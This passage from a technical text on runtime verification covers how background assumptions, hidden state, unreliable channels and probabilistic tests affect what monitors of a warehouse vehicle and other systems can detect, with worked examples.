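Henzinger and Sarac work out what a monitor can report when it ignores some continuations. Let P be the assumption to be monitored and B a background assumption, the set of traces the engineer considers possible. B may come from knowledge of the system or its environment, or from the verdict of another monitor.

A prefix with at least one continuation in B refutes P under B if all its continuations in B violate P, and confirms P under B if they all satisfy P. P is monitorable under B if every prefix of a trace in B has a finite extension that refutes or confirms P under B.

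In the main example, one of three events occurs at each step: a request, an acknowledgement or "other". The property P requires that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement. P alone is not monitorable, because any prefix could be followed by endless acknowledgements, which would satisfy P, or by endless requests, which would violate it. The background assumption B is that if two requests occur with no acknowledgement between them, no acknowledgement ever comes after the second. B would hold for a server that crashes when it receives a second request before acknowledging the first.

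Under B, if two more requests follow any prefix, no further acknowledgements are possible, so the last request stays unanswered and P is false. P is therefore monitorable under B. But if the vehicle sends one request, gets no answer and never sends another, it violates P without raising an alarm, because an acknowledgement could still arrive at any step.

The stronger notion matters for a safety proof here too. P is refutable under B, or safe relative to B, if every trace in B that violates P has a prefix that refutes P under B. Henzinger (1992) introduced relative safety in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* to explain why a response within a deadline behaves much like a safety property when time is certain to advance. GF fresh is refutable under the dead-sensor rule because any trace in which fresh readings stop for good contains five stale readings in a row.

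*Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, by Gorostiaga and Sánchez, gives the example of the formula "G p or F q", which no prefix can refute on its own. But suppose that once q is false, it stays false forever. If q is false at the first step, it never occurs, so the first failure of p refutes the formula.

### Changing the background assumption

Henzinger and Sarac prove that, for a fixed background assumption B, "not", "and" and "or" preserve monitorability under B. The proof is the same as the one without a background assumption, except that every extension must stay within B. Any finite combination of properties that are refutable or confirmable under B is therefore monitorable under B.

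A stronger background assumption can make a property harder to monitor, even though it leaves fewer continuations to consider. Henzinger and Sarac give an example, restated here for the vehicle. Let P be "the sensor never sends a fault code, and from some moment on the link stays up". With no background assumption, P is monitorable, because a fault code could follow any prefix and would refute P. Now let the background assumption B be "the sensor never sends a fault code". B excludes every prefix that could refute P, so P amounts to FG link-up, which no finite record can settle.

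Relative safety doesn't have this problem, because a property that is refutable under one assumption is also refutable under any stronger one. Suppose P is refutable under B, and C is a stronger assumption, so that every trace in C is also in B. Any trace in C that violates P has a prefix whose continuations in B all violate P. Every continuation of that prefix in C is also in B, so the same prefix refutes P under C.

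An engineer may also have two possible background assumptions and not know which is right. Let P be the property that fresh readings come infinitely often or the link is up infinitely often. According to one manual, fresh readings come infinitely often if the sensor ever sends a restart message. According to another, the link is up only finitely often, and fresh readings also come only finitely often if the sensor ever sends a restart message. A restart message therefore confirms P under the first manual and refutes it under the second. If the engineer knows only that one of the manuals is right, P is not monitorable, because no later record can show which one is right. Henzinger and Sarac, from whom this example is adapted, prove that P remains monitorable when only one of two assumptions is known to hold, if the two can never lead to opposite verdicts on the same run.

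### Every property has a background assumption that makes it refutable

It is always possible to find a B under which P is refutable. The construction, which Henzinger and Sarac take from Henzinger's 1992 paper, excludes the traces that violate P without having a bad prefix. With cl(P) for the closure of P, this gives

B = P ∪ (all traces outside cl(P)).

Every trace in B either satisfies P or violates it in a way that a finite record shows. If P is not already refutable, adding any other trace to B would make that false.

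An example of P is "the vehicle never leaves its aisle, and it eventually reaches the dock". B is then the assumption "the vehicle leaves its aisle or eventually reaches the dock", which excludes the traces on which the vehicle stays in its aisle forever without reaching the dock. Under B, every violation of P involves leaving the aisle, which the monitor detects. But B itself has no bad prefix. The construction has moved the part of P that no record can refute into the background assumption B, which no monitor checks.

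GF a ("a occurs infinitely often") is never refutable, so its closure contains all traces and the formula gives B = GF a. Under this assumption GF a has no violations, so its monitor reports "satisfied" before the first observation, whatever happens afterwards. The same is true of every assumption that is never refutable, including F ack and FG link-up.

Henzinger and Sarac give two similar constructions, one that makes a property confirmable and one that makes it monitorable. For GF a, the first returns the negation of GF a, so the monitor reports "violated" from the start. The second returns the empty set, which allows no traces. The dead-sensor rule is more useful because it adds a fact about the sensor that GF fresh doesn't contain.

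### When a verdict depends on something nobody checks

If a monitor's verdict on P under B is wrong, then B is false on the actual trace. Whether the engineer can discover the error depends on B. The dead-sensor rule is refutable, since a fresh reading after five stale ones violates it. If the monitor has wrongly reported that GF fresh is violated, a fresh reading must eventually arrive, though possibly late, and the first one exposes the mistake. When B can be violated without a bad prefix, a verdict can stay wrong forever with no evidence of the error in the log.

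A monitor can also need a background assumption to reach a verdict at all. In an example from Gorostiaga and Sánchez, a monitor starts while a program is already running and must determine which process holds which lock. When a process frees a lock, the monitor can infer that this process held it. If every lock is eventually freed, the monitor will in time identify every process that held a lock at the start. Each conclusion comes from an observed event, so it would be correct even if the assumption were false. But if a process crashes while holding a lock, the monitor may wait forever for the release, and no finite trace can refute the assumption that every lock is eventually freed.

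Two monitors that rely on each other can be worse than no monitor. Suppose the distance sensor is mounted on a wall and transmits by radio, so that a reading is fresh exactly when the link is up. One monitor checks GF fresh and relies on GF link-up, while the other checks GF link-up and relies on GF fresh. Each monitor's background assumption implies the property it checks, so both report "satisfied" before the first observation. If the link then goes down for good, both assumptions are false, but both monitors still report "satisfied". No prefix contradicts either background assumption, because the link could still come back.

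Mutual reliance does less harm if both assumptions are refutable and each monitor also reports when the trace so far can no longer be extended to satisfy the assumption that monitor relies on. Suppose the monitor for P assumes Q, the monitor for Q assumes P, and the trace violates P. Because P is refutable, some prefix of the trace cannot be extended to satisfy P, whether or not Q is assumed. If that prefix can still be extended to satisfy Q, the monitor for P reports a violation. Otherwise it reports that Q has failed. The engineer gets an alarm in both cases, though it may name the wrong assumption. This works only if the monitor keeps running after it has reported "satisfied".

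### Ordering the assumptions by reliance

The following procedure finds the verdicts that depend on something unchecked:

1. For each monitor, write down everything its verdicts rely on, including facts taken from the model.
2. Mark as checked every assumption that is refutable without a background assumption.
3. Mark as checked every further assumption that is refutable under the ones already marked. Repeat this step until it adds nothing.
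4. Leave the rest unchecked. Flag every unchecked assumption on which some verdict relies, directly or through other assumptions, and flag that verdict too.

Each checked assumption then needs a monitor that relies only on assumptions marked in earlier rounds. With such monitors, no checked assumption can fail without some monitor raising an alarm. Suppose at least one fails on a trace, and consider a failed assumption from the earliest round. Its monitor relies only on assumptions from earlier rounds, which all hold on this trace, so the trace lies in the monitor's background. The failed assumption is refutable under that background, so some prefix of the trace refutes it and its monitor raises an alarm.

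The order in which the engineer marks assumptions doesn't affect the final list, because relative safety still holds when the background becomes stronger. If the procedure used "monitorable" instead of "refutable", the order could affect the list, as the fault-code example shows.

For the vehicle, suppose the engineer also has a resending rule, which says that the server keeps sending the acknowledgement, so it arrives no later than the first step at which the link is up. A step with the link up and no acknowledgement so far would refute this rule. The engineer monitors F ack while assuming the resending rule and FG link-up. Together these imply F ack, so the monitor reports "satisfied" from the start.

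| Assumption | What its monitor relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Nothing further | Checked, round 1 |
| Dead-sensor rule | Nothing further | Checked, round 1 |
| Resending rule | Nothing further | Checked, round 1 |
| Fresh readings: GF fresh | Dead-sensor rule | Checked, round 2 |
| Link: FG link-up | No monitor can refute it | Unchecked and flagged |
| Acknowledgement: F ack | Resending rule, FG link-up | Unchecked, verdict flagged |

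If the link never comes up, no acknowledgement arrives, but the monitor of F ack still reports "satisfied". The engineer can fix this by relying on "the link is up at least once in the first 600 steps" instead of FG link-up. This assumption is refutable and, with the resending rule, still implies F ack. F ack then moves to the checked assumptions, and an alarm goes off if the link stays down for that first minute. FG link-up stays unchecked, but no verdict depends on it any more.

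The table omits the load and message-loss assumptions because checking them requires other tools. Every such list should include the assumption that the clock keeps ticking, which also goes unchecked. A second computer could detect a frozen clock and raise an alarm, but only if its own clock kept ticking.

### A model of the system as the background assumption

Someone with a safety proof already has a model of the machine and can use the whole model as the background. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta build monitors this way in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*. Their program extends the construction by Bauer and colleagues, which has one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and combines each automaton with the model. The verdict depends on which of the two combinations still have possible states after an observation.

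| States left for the formula | States left for the negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Some | undecided |
| Some | None | satisfied |
| None | Some | violated |
| None | None | out of model |

The fourth verdict means that the model allows no run that matches the observations. In one example the formula is "p never occurs", and the model allows p at most once. The first p violates the formula. The operator can then reset the monitor, which restarts the evaluation of the formula from the current step but keeps the earlier observations. Since the model allows no further p, the monitor reports "satisfied". A second p changes the verdict to "out of model".

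This verdict makes the approach much safer because it reveals many, though not all, failures of the background assumption. The models that Cimatti and colleagues use consist of a starting condition, rules for moving from one state to the next, and "justice requirements", which are conditions that must hold infinitely often (written GF p). A run on which p stops for good violates the model, but every prefix of that run may still have a continuation that the model allows. The fourth verdict therefore detects only violations of the model's closure. Before relying on a "satisfied" verdict, an engineer should check whether it still holds without the justice requirements.

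### Experiments with early verdicts

To measure the effect of a background assumption, Cimatti and colleagues built monitors for 55 formula patterns from Dwyer and colleagues, each once without an assumption and once assuming that a condition s becomes true at most twice. The assumption made eight unmonitorable formulas monitorable. One has the form "whenever p occurs, s eventually follows". Once s has become true and then false twice, it cannot become true again, so any later p refutes the formula.

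They then generated 500 random traces of 50 states each, all consistent with the assumption. For 15 of the patterns, the monitor with the assumption reached a definite verdict earlier on some traces. For five of these, it did so on more than 50 traces.

We can infer little about missed failures from these gains. If p occurs and s never does, the trace violates the formula and satisfies the assumption, but no prefix refutes the formula because s still has two chances to occur. The monitor would therefore miss a server that never answers any request. Cimatti and colleagues concede that the assumption may look artificial, and they add a second test with a more realistic model.

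The second model describes a factory line where bottles receive one ingredient at position 0 and another at position 1. Whenever the belt stands still, any bottle at position 2 must contain both. A fault that the monitor cannot observe may prevent a filling. In one run, the fault occurs at state 4, and the monitor with the model reports a violation at state 6, while the bottle is still at position 0. Without the model, the monitor reports the violation at state 10, when the bottle has reached position 2.

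The verdict at state 6 is a prediction based on the model's assumption that a bottle missing an ingredient stays incomplete and moves down the line. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that a recovery process could use the warning to remove the bottle. The incomplete bottle would then never reach position 2, so the predicted violation wouldn't happen. A model used for such warnings should therefore include the possible responses to them. Otherwise, a successful recovery will look like an error in the model.

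With a suitable model, a monitor can refute even an "eventually" property after a few observations. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, extends the method to models with numerical variables and illustrates it with a water heater. The water temperature changes by 10 to 20 degrees per step, rising while the heater is on until it reaches 100 degrees and falling while the heater is off until it reaches zero. Only a permanent fault can switch the heater off. The property is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the temperature eventually reaches 100 degrees.

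The heater receives a command to switch on at the first reading, and the monitor reads temperatures of 0, 20 and 10 degrees. The fall from 20 to 10 shows that the heater is off. In the model, this means that the heater has the permanent fault and the water will never reach 100 degrees, so the monitor reports a violation after the third reading. If a technician repairs the heater and the temperature rises again, the trace no longer fits the model, so later readings can show that the verdict was unfounded.

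The property can also have a deadline, such as reaching 100 degrees within seven steps. If the water is still below 40 degrees after four steps, it cannot reach 100 in three more steps, even at the maximum rate. The monitor then reports the violation three steps before the deadline.

### The real-time extension

Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) extend the method to continuous time in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, using automata with clocks as models. They prove that a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict can later change only to "out of model". They also prove that a stronger assumption or a more precise observation never makes a definite verdict undecided, although it can reveal that the observations don't fit the model.

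One of the paper's experiments uses a chain of ten events, each coming 50 to 100 time units after the previous one. The property requires the tenth event to come at most 675 units after the first. The three intervals after the seventh event take 150 to 300 units in total, so the chain is certain to meet the deadline if the seventh event comes within 375 units of the first and certain to miss it if that event comes after more than 525.

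Of 1,000 random runs that followed the model, the monitor with the model reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522. The monitor without the model did so in only 33, all of them runs in which the ninth event already came after the deadline. Because every run followed the model, the experiment measures how much earlier a monitor reaches a verdict with a correct model, but not how often a slightly wrong model would lead to false verdicts.

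### What reliance costs and saves

A monitor that uses a model of the system has to track which states the model could be in, as well as the formula it is checking. Tian (2022) notes in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* that monitoring under assumptions is in general as complex as model checking, which automatically proves that every run of a model satisfies a formula. Runtime monitoring is attractive partly because it avoids that complexity.

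In another experiment of the 2024 paper, the model describes several jobs that share two resources. With seven jobs, the slowest verdict came 38 milliseconds after an observation. With nine jobs, the model had 14,336 locations and the slowest verdict took 1.3 seconds. The warehouse vehicle makes an observation every 0.1 seconds, so a monitor using the nine-job model would be too slow for it. For the water heater, the fastest method that Cimatti and colleagues compared took about 0.9 seconds to check both properties on three readings. They suggest using such monitors where observations are infrequent, as on planetary explorers.

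A background assumption can also make a monitor smaller. Henzinger and Sarac consider monitors that use counters to check properties comparing how often different events have occurred. Suppose the vehicle's deliveries must never outnumber its pickups, and its pickups must never outnumber the orders. A monitor needs two counters, one for the difference between pickups and deliveries and one for the difference between orders and pickups. Under the assumption that pickups never exceed orders, it needs only the first. In general, for a chain of k such comparisons, assuming ℓ of them reduces the number of counters from k to k − ℓ.

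However, checking the assumed comparisons takes ℓ counters, so an engineer who wants every comparison checked still needs k counters in total, unless another system, such as the one that manages the orders, already monitors some of the comparisons.

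## Assumptions about states and events the monitor does not see

An assumption that can be refuted when every quantity is visible can become unrefutable when one of them is hidden. The warehouse vehicle has no scale, so its log does not record the load. If the weight affects nothing else in the log, the log looks the same for 40 kg and 60 kg, and no finite record can refute the load assumption, G (load ≤ 50 kg). With a scale, a logged load of 60 kg would refute it, just as a weak braking step refutes the braking assumption.

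### What a partial record can refute

Bollig treats partial observation as a projection. The full trace lists everything that is true at each step, and the projection keeps only what the observer can see. For example, if the observer cannot see the load, "full brake, speed 1.7 m/s, load 60 kg" becomes "full brake, speed 1.7 m/s". Many different traces usually have the same projection.

A record refutes an assumption if no trace that fits the model and satisfies the assumption could have produced the same observations so far. If even one such trace exists, the verdict stays "undecided". The model is essential because only it links what the observer sees to what is hidden. Without a model, for example, any hidden load would be consistent with any observed sequence of speeds.

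As before, a monitor can keep track of the set of states the model could be in, which Bollig calls a belief set. It now has to follow every step that matches the latest observation, whatever its hidden part. Each state also includes whether the hidden event has occurred. If the event has occurred in every remaining state, the record proves that it happened.

### How long a hidden fault stays hidden

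Bollig compares four small systems. Each can either send a normal signal p forever without error or have one error at some step. The observer sees p and a second signal r, but not the error. The assumption is that the error never occurs.

| System | A run with an error | When the record proves the error |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Error during a p step, one more p, then r forever | Two steps later |
| S2 | Error during a p step, then p forever | Never |
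| S3 | Error in a step without p, then p forever | At once |
| S4 | Error during a p step, any finite number of further p steps, then r forever | When r arrives, with no limit on the delay |

In S2, a run with an error looks exactly like a run without one to the monitor, so the monitor can never refute the assumption. In the other three systems, every error eventually becomes visible to the monitor.

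Detecting the error in S3 depends on the observer noticing a step in which nothing visible happens. Bollig normally assumes that every step produces an observation, even an empty one. In a variant, empty steps leave no entry in the record, so the observer cannot detect the error in S3, just as it cannot detect the one in S2.

The delay in S4 has no bound, because for any D, some run sends p for more than D steps after the error. Detection also relies on the model's assumption that r eventually follows an error. If the part that sends r breaks, the error may never be detected, and no finite record will contradict the model. Bollig notes that in finite-state models without such "eventually" conditions, if detection is certain, it comes within a fixed number of steps. An engineer who finds that detection is certain but has no bound in a finite-state model can therefore look for the "eventually"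 condition it depends on.

A record fails to prove an error within D steps exactly when the model allows two traces, one with an error at some step k and one with no error up to step k + D, that look the same to the monitor up to step k + D. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side and allowing only moves that look alike. Bollig states that deciding whether a record always proves an error within D steps takes polynomial time if the input gives D in unary, as D marks.

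Bollig proves that detection within D steps is equivalent to guaranteeing that, as long as no error has occurred, the record always proves there was none up to D steps ago. In S1, ten observations of p prove that the first eight steps were error-free, whereas in S4 even a million observations of p do not prove that any step was error-free.

This equivalence can fail when several observers do not share their records. Suppose each error sends a signal to either the vehicle's computer or the warehouse server, but not both. One of them will always detect the error. But if the vehicle's computer has received no signal, an error may still have occurred and sent its signal only to the server.

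### Monitorability when part of the state is hidden

The definition of monitorability also applies to partial observation, with two changes. Bollig requires that every record the model can produce has a finite extension that is also possible in the model and proves the property true or false. "No error ever occurs" is not monitorable in S2, but it is in S1, because r could follow any record of p steps there.

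Bollig's decision procedure uses three automata:

1. Build one belief-set monitor that recognises records proving the property true, and another for records proving it false.
2. Build an automaton that recognises the records the model can produce.
3. Run all three side by side, and check that from every combination they can reach, they can go on to one with a definite verdict.

The search always ends because there are finitely many combinations. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ belief sets, though, so the number of combinations may be exponential.

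As with full observation, monitorability is too weak a requirement for an assumption in a safety proof. Suppose a system can have either the error from S1 or the error from S2. After any record of p steps, r could still arrive and prove an error, so the assumption is monitorable even though the error from S2 never causes an alarm.

It also helps to know whether any record could prove that the hidden event happened. Security researchers call a system opaque if no record could, which is desirable when the event is a secret. Bollig shows that deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, so checking that the record reveals every error within D steps is probably much easier than checking that it never reveals one.

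### The load assumption and three remedies

If the load affects neither the braking nor anything else in the log, the vehicle behaves like S2. Now suppose the model links load to braking, the empty vehicle weighs 150 kg, and the brakes produce a force between 600 and 660 newtons. In one full-brake step of 0.1 s, the speed falls by the force times 0.1, divided by the total mass.

| Load | Fall in speed per full-brake step |
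|---|---|
| 50 kg | 0.30 to 0.33 m/s |
| 60 kg | 0.29 to 0.31 m/s |
| 80 kg | 0.26 to 0.29 m/s |

Under this model, a vehicle with a permitted load slows by at least 0.30 m/s in each full braking step, unless it comes to rest first. A smaller drop in speed refutes the load assumption only if the figures for the brakes are right, because brakes that produce less than 600 newtons could also cause it. The monitor detects any load above 70 kg at the first full braking step that does not bring the vehicle to rest, but it may never detect a load between 50 and 70 kg. It cannot detect any overload if the vehicle never brakes fully.

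The same weak step refutes the braking assumption directly. If the proof uses the load only to derive the braking figure, the engineer can drop the load assumption and keep the braking assumption. The proof then still holds for an overloaded vehicle if its braking is strong enough. But if the overload makes the braking too weak, the first sign may come during an emergency stop, when it is too late to unload the vehicle.

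One remedy is to add a scale, which can reveal an overload before the vehicle moves. But the engineer must then also assume that the scale's readings are accurate to within its stated error.

Another option is for the vehicle to brake fully once on a clear stretch of floor after each loading. This reveals every load above 70 kg without new hardware. A lighter overload may pass the test, but only if the brakes slow the vehicle enough. The test gives little information about how well the brakes will work if they overheat or wear later in the trip.

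The engineer can also widen the proof to cover every load the vehicle can carry. Suppose the motor cannot move the vehicle with more than 110 kg on board. The engineer must then lower the braking assumption to 0.23 m/s per step, which increases the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 0.67 m to 0.87 m. If obstacles are visible from 1.5 m away, the vehicle can tolerate three stale readings in a row instead of four. If each reading is again stale with probability 0.1, the expected number of alarms rises from 2.6 to 26 per shift.

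Of these remedies, only widening the proof removes the need to know the load. For this vehicle, though, a test braking is probably the best first step, because it measures the quantity the proof uses and takes only a few seconds per trip.

### Records with missing or altered entries

The monitor may also fail to receive correct data about a quantity that is visible in principle. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) gives the example of the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages days late. Even dedicated debugging channels can lose data when many events occur at once.

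Kauffman and colleagues model such faults as mutations of the finite record. A property is immune to a mutation if the mutation never changes the monitor's verdict. A verdict is trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite the mutation. A property that is not immune can still have one trustworthy verdict. For example, "the sensor never sends a fault code" is not immune to message loss, because a lost message may have contained a fault code. But losing messages cannot create a fault code, so an alarm is still correct.

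The table compares this property with the braking assumption, for a monitor that compares each speed with the next one it receives.

| Mutation | "The sensor never sends a fault code" | Braking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: an entry disappears | Can hide a violation | Can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
| Stutter: an entry appears twice | No effect | Can cause a false alarm |
| Reordering: two neighbouring entries swap places | No effect | Can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
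| Corruption: another entry replaces the true one | Can hide a violation or cause a false alarm | Can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |

For example, suppose the speed falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and then to 1.6 m/s under full braking, and the braking is too weak in both steps. If the entry for 1.8 m/s is missing, the monitor sees a single fall of 0.4 m/s and raises no alarm. If the entry for 2.0 m/s appears twice, the monitor sees a full-brake step with no fall in speed, even if the brakes work perfectly.

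Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one mutation of a given kind is immune to any number of them, and that the same holds for trustworthy verdicts. For immunity, this is because each further mutation is a single mutation of the record left by the previous one, and so makes no difference. The engineer therefore doesn't have to estimate how many messages the radio will lose. Kauffman and colleagues also give an algorithm that tests for immunity, and conclude that monitors can check many of the most common properties over unreliable channels.

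The braking assumption is not immune to any of the four mutations. If the messages were numbered, the monitor could ignore duplicates, restore the order and notice gaps, but it still wouldn't have the missing values. In *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues represent an uncertain entry by the set of values it could have had, and their monitor follows all of them.

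A monitor can sometimes use a background assumption to recover a missing value. In one of Kallwies and colleagues' examples, the assumption is that whenever p is true at one step, q is true at the next. If the value of p is missing at step 1 and q is false at step 2, then p must have been false at step 1.

Researchers have defined immunity and trustworthiness in several ways that do not obviously agree. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic for stating and comparing these definitions. It has separate operators for observing another step, for applying a mutation, and for what a record determines. The four mutations in the table are the basic ones, and an engineer can combine them, for example to describe a channel that reorders messages and then loses some. The mutations change only the observed part of a trace and leave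 its future unchanged.

Ferguson and colleagues show that the logic can express three of the main definitions of monitorability and many known results about noise. They do not analyse how hard its formulas are to check, so the framework is more useful for choosing a definition than for testing a particular assumption. Kauffman and colleagues' algorithm is a more direct way to do the latter.

### Measurements with bounded error

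Sensors are rarely exact. Suppose the engineer adds a scale whose reading is always within 2 kg of the true load. A reading of 51 kg is then consistent with any load from 49 to 53 kg, so it doesn't refute the assumption that the load is at most 50 kg. Only a reading above 52 kg would refute it.

An alarm set at 52 kg is never false, but it can miss a true load of up to 54 kg. If the engineer sets it at 48 kg instead, it catches every load above 50 kg, but a permitted load of 47 kg can trigger it. No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed overloads. The engineer can keep the higher threshold if the proof covers every load up to 54 kg.

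In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) divide the work between proof and monitor in a similar way for hybrid systems, which combine software decisions with continuous motion. The monitor, which extends their earlier ModelPlex method, raises an alarm only if no true values within the error bounds could explain the readings. Because this test is lenient, the proof must show that the controller is safe for every true value within the error bounds around each reading. They prove that the two parts together keep the system safe as long as the monitor's condition holds.

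They treat imprecise actuators in the same way. The monitor checks whether some permitted difference between the command and its physical effect could explain the motion. This is why the brake calculation used a range of 600 to 660 newtons.

A monitor that compares only two consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes is constant, with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings within that error can differ by up to 0.2, so the monitor accepts any change up to that size. After n steps, the true speed may have drifted, without triggering an alarm, by up to 0.2 × (n + 1) from the model's prediction.

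The remedy is to keep track of the range of values that fit all the readings so far. Suppose the load stays constant during a trip, and the scale shows 44, 45, 46, 47, 48 and 49 kg. Consecutive readings differ by only 1 kg, well within the permitted 4 kg. But the load can be at most 46 kg according to the first reading and must be at least 47 kg according to the last, so no constant load fits both.

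| Reading | Loads that fit this reading | Loads that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 44 kg | 42 to 46 kg | 42 to 46 kg |
| 45 kg | 43 to 47 kg | 43 to 46 kg |
| 46 kg | 44 to 48 kg | 44 to 46 kg |
| 47 kg | 45 to 49 kg | 45 to 46 kg |
| 48 kg | 46 to 50 kg | 46 kg |
| 49 kg | 47 to 51 kg | none |

The monitor only needs to store the two ends of the range, not the whole history. An empty range means that either the load changed or the scale's error exceeded its bound, but it does not reveal which. Mitsch and Platzer's safety theorems exclude the second possibility by assuming that the sensors are not faulty. If the scale always reads 10 kg too low, its readings can still be consistent with each other, and the monitor will miss a 55 kg load.

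### When accuracy replaces certainty

Some hidden states make certain observations more likely, but the observations never show conclusively that the system is in one of those states. A hidden Markov model describes such a system, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities while the observer sees only a signal from each state.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor reports "dry" on a dry road and "icy" in the other two states. After the signals "dry, icy, icy", the car is on the ice with probability 9/22 and off the road with probability 13/22, or about 59%. The signals do not refute the assumption that the car is on the road, but the assumption is now more likely to be false than true.

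Van der Maas and Junges define a record's risk as the probability of a dangerous state given that record. In the example, a correct monitor raises an alarm exactly when the risk exceeds 25%. For records of up to three observations, a monitor can do this by raising an alarm after two "icy" signals in a row. After "dry, icy, icy", this alarm is wrong 41% of the time, so a monitor can be correct about the risk and still be wrong about the state of the car. Checking that a monitor never misclassifies a record up to a given length is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their program nevertheless found monitors that are provably correct on 10²² records.

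A related problem is to find out which of two hidden Markov models produced a sequence of observations, which Kiefer and Sistla (2015) study in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*. With other colleagues, Sistla developed a notion of monitorability in which accuracy replaces certainty. It uses two probabilities:

- Acceptance accuracy is the probability that the monitor never raises an alarm, given that the run satisfies the property.
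- Rejection accuracy is the probability that it does raise one, given that the run violates the property.

A system is monitorable in this sense if, for every target below 1, some monitor has both accuracies at or above that target. It is strongly monitorable if some monitor has both accuracies equal to 1.

By this standard, even GF fresh can be monitorable. Suppose a working distance sensor gives a stale reading with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps, and a dead sensor gives only stale readings. The monitor cannot see whether the sensor is dead. After n fresh readings, it raises an alarm if at least 6 + 2 log₁₀(n + 1) stale readings follow in a row.

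If the sensor dies, the run of stale readings eventually grows long enough to trigger an alarm, so the rejection accuracy is 1. For a working sensor, the probability of a false alarm after the nth fresh reading is at most 10⁻⁶/(n + 1)². The sum over all n is less than two in a million, even if the vehicle runs forever. Replacing the 6 in the exponent with a larger number brings the acceptance accuracy as close to 1 as the engineer likes. After an hour of normal operation, the monitor needs 16 consecutive stale readings, or 1.6 s, to detect a dead sensor.

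The sensor is not strongly monitorable, because a working sensor could produce any finite run of stale readings. Any alarm could therefore be false, but a monitor that never raises one would miss every dead sensor. The accuracy figures depend on the probability being 0.1 and the readings being independent, so they don't hold for a sensor with a dirty lens.

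## Which probabilistic assumptions can be refuted, and how

The message-loss assumption limits the probability of losing the next message to 0.1, but it allows every finite record, so it has no bad prefix. Even 1,000 losses in a row can happen, with a probability of up to 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰.

Observations of a running system cannot logically refute most probabilistic assumptions. As Genin and Kelly point out, a random sample is often logically compatible with every probability distribution under consideration. An assumption that gives some outcome a probability of zero is an exception, because a single occurrence of that outcome refutes it.

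A monitor can still raise an alarm at a finite time if the engineer accepts a small chance that the alarm is false. A monitor's level is the highest allowed probability that it ever raises a false alarm. An engineer who tests each shift's log separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 shifts. With a monitor of level 0.01, the chance is at most 1% however long the vehicle runs.

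A monitor that never raises an alarm also has level 0.01, so the engineer needs a second requirement. A power-one test is a monitor of fixed level that eventually raises an alarm with probability one if a stated alternative to the assumption is true. For probabilistic assumptions, such a test takes the place of a bad prefix.

### A bet against the message-loss assumption

One way to build such a monitor is to let it place imaginary bets. The monitor stores a number called its wealth, which starts at 1. Whenever the network loses a message, the monitor multiplies the wealth by 3, and whenever the network delivers one, it multiplies the wealth by 7/9. If the probability of a loss is p, the expected multiplier is

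3p + (7/9)(1 − p) = 7/9 + (20/9)p.

This is 1 at p = 0.1 and less than 1 for smaller p, so the wealth cannot grow on average while the assumption holds. A bet with this property is called fair.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. This gives it a level of 0.01, meaning that if the assumption is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/100. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 100. Its expected wealth is still at most 1 at any time. If the wealth reached 100 with a probability above 1/100, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 1. This bound is Ville's inequality. For any other level α, the threshold is 1/α.

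If the network loses nine of the first ten messages, the wealth is 3⁹ × 7/9, or about 15,300, so the monitor has raised an alarm. The assumption could still be true, but if it is, the probability of losing at least nine of ten messages is less than one in 100 million.

If the true loss rate is 0.3, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154 per message. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 30 messages.

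The factors 3 and 7/9 are the ratios 0.3/0.1 and 0.7/0.9, which compare a suspected loss rate of 0.3 with the permitted rate of 0.1. They give the fastest growth if the true rate is 0.3. The table shows the best bets for other rates.

| True loss rate | Factor for a loss | Factor for a delivery | Messages until the alarm, at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.556 | about 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.778 | about 30 |
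| 0.2 | 2 | 0.889 | about 100 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.944 | about 380 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.978 | about 2,200 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.989 | about 8,500 |

No other test can raise an alarm much sooner on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that for independent observations with a fixed distribution, the average time to an alarm is at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the nearest permitted one. KL divergence measures how fast observations from one distribution build up evidence against another. For lost messages, this divergence is the growth rate of the best bet, so the last column also gives the lower bounds.

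Tightening the level from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of messages the monitor needs. Halving the loss rate's excess over 0.1 roughly quadruples that number, so small violations take much longer to detect. At ten messages a second, the monitor needs about three seconds to detect a loss rate of 0.3 and about a quarter of an hour to detect 0.11.

### Unknown loss rates and late faults

The engineer doesn't know the true loss rate in advance, and a bet designed for the wrong rate can miss a false assumption. The bet with factors 3 and 7/9 loses wealth in the long run if the true rate is below about 0.19. At a rate of 0.12, for example, the assumption is false, but the bet's wealth tends to zero and the alarm may never sound.

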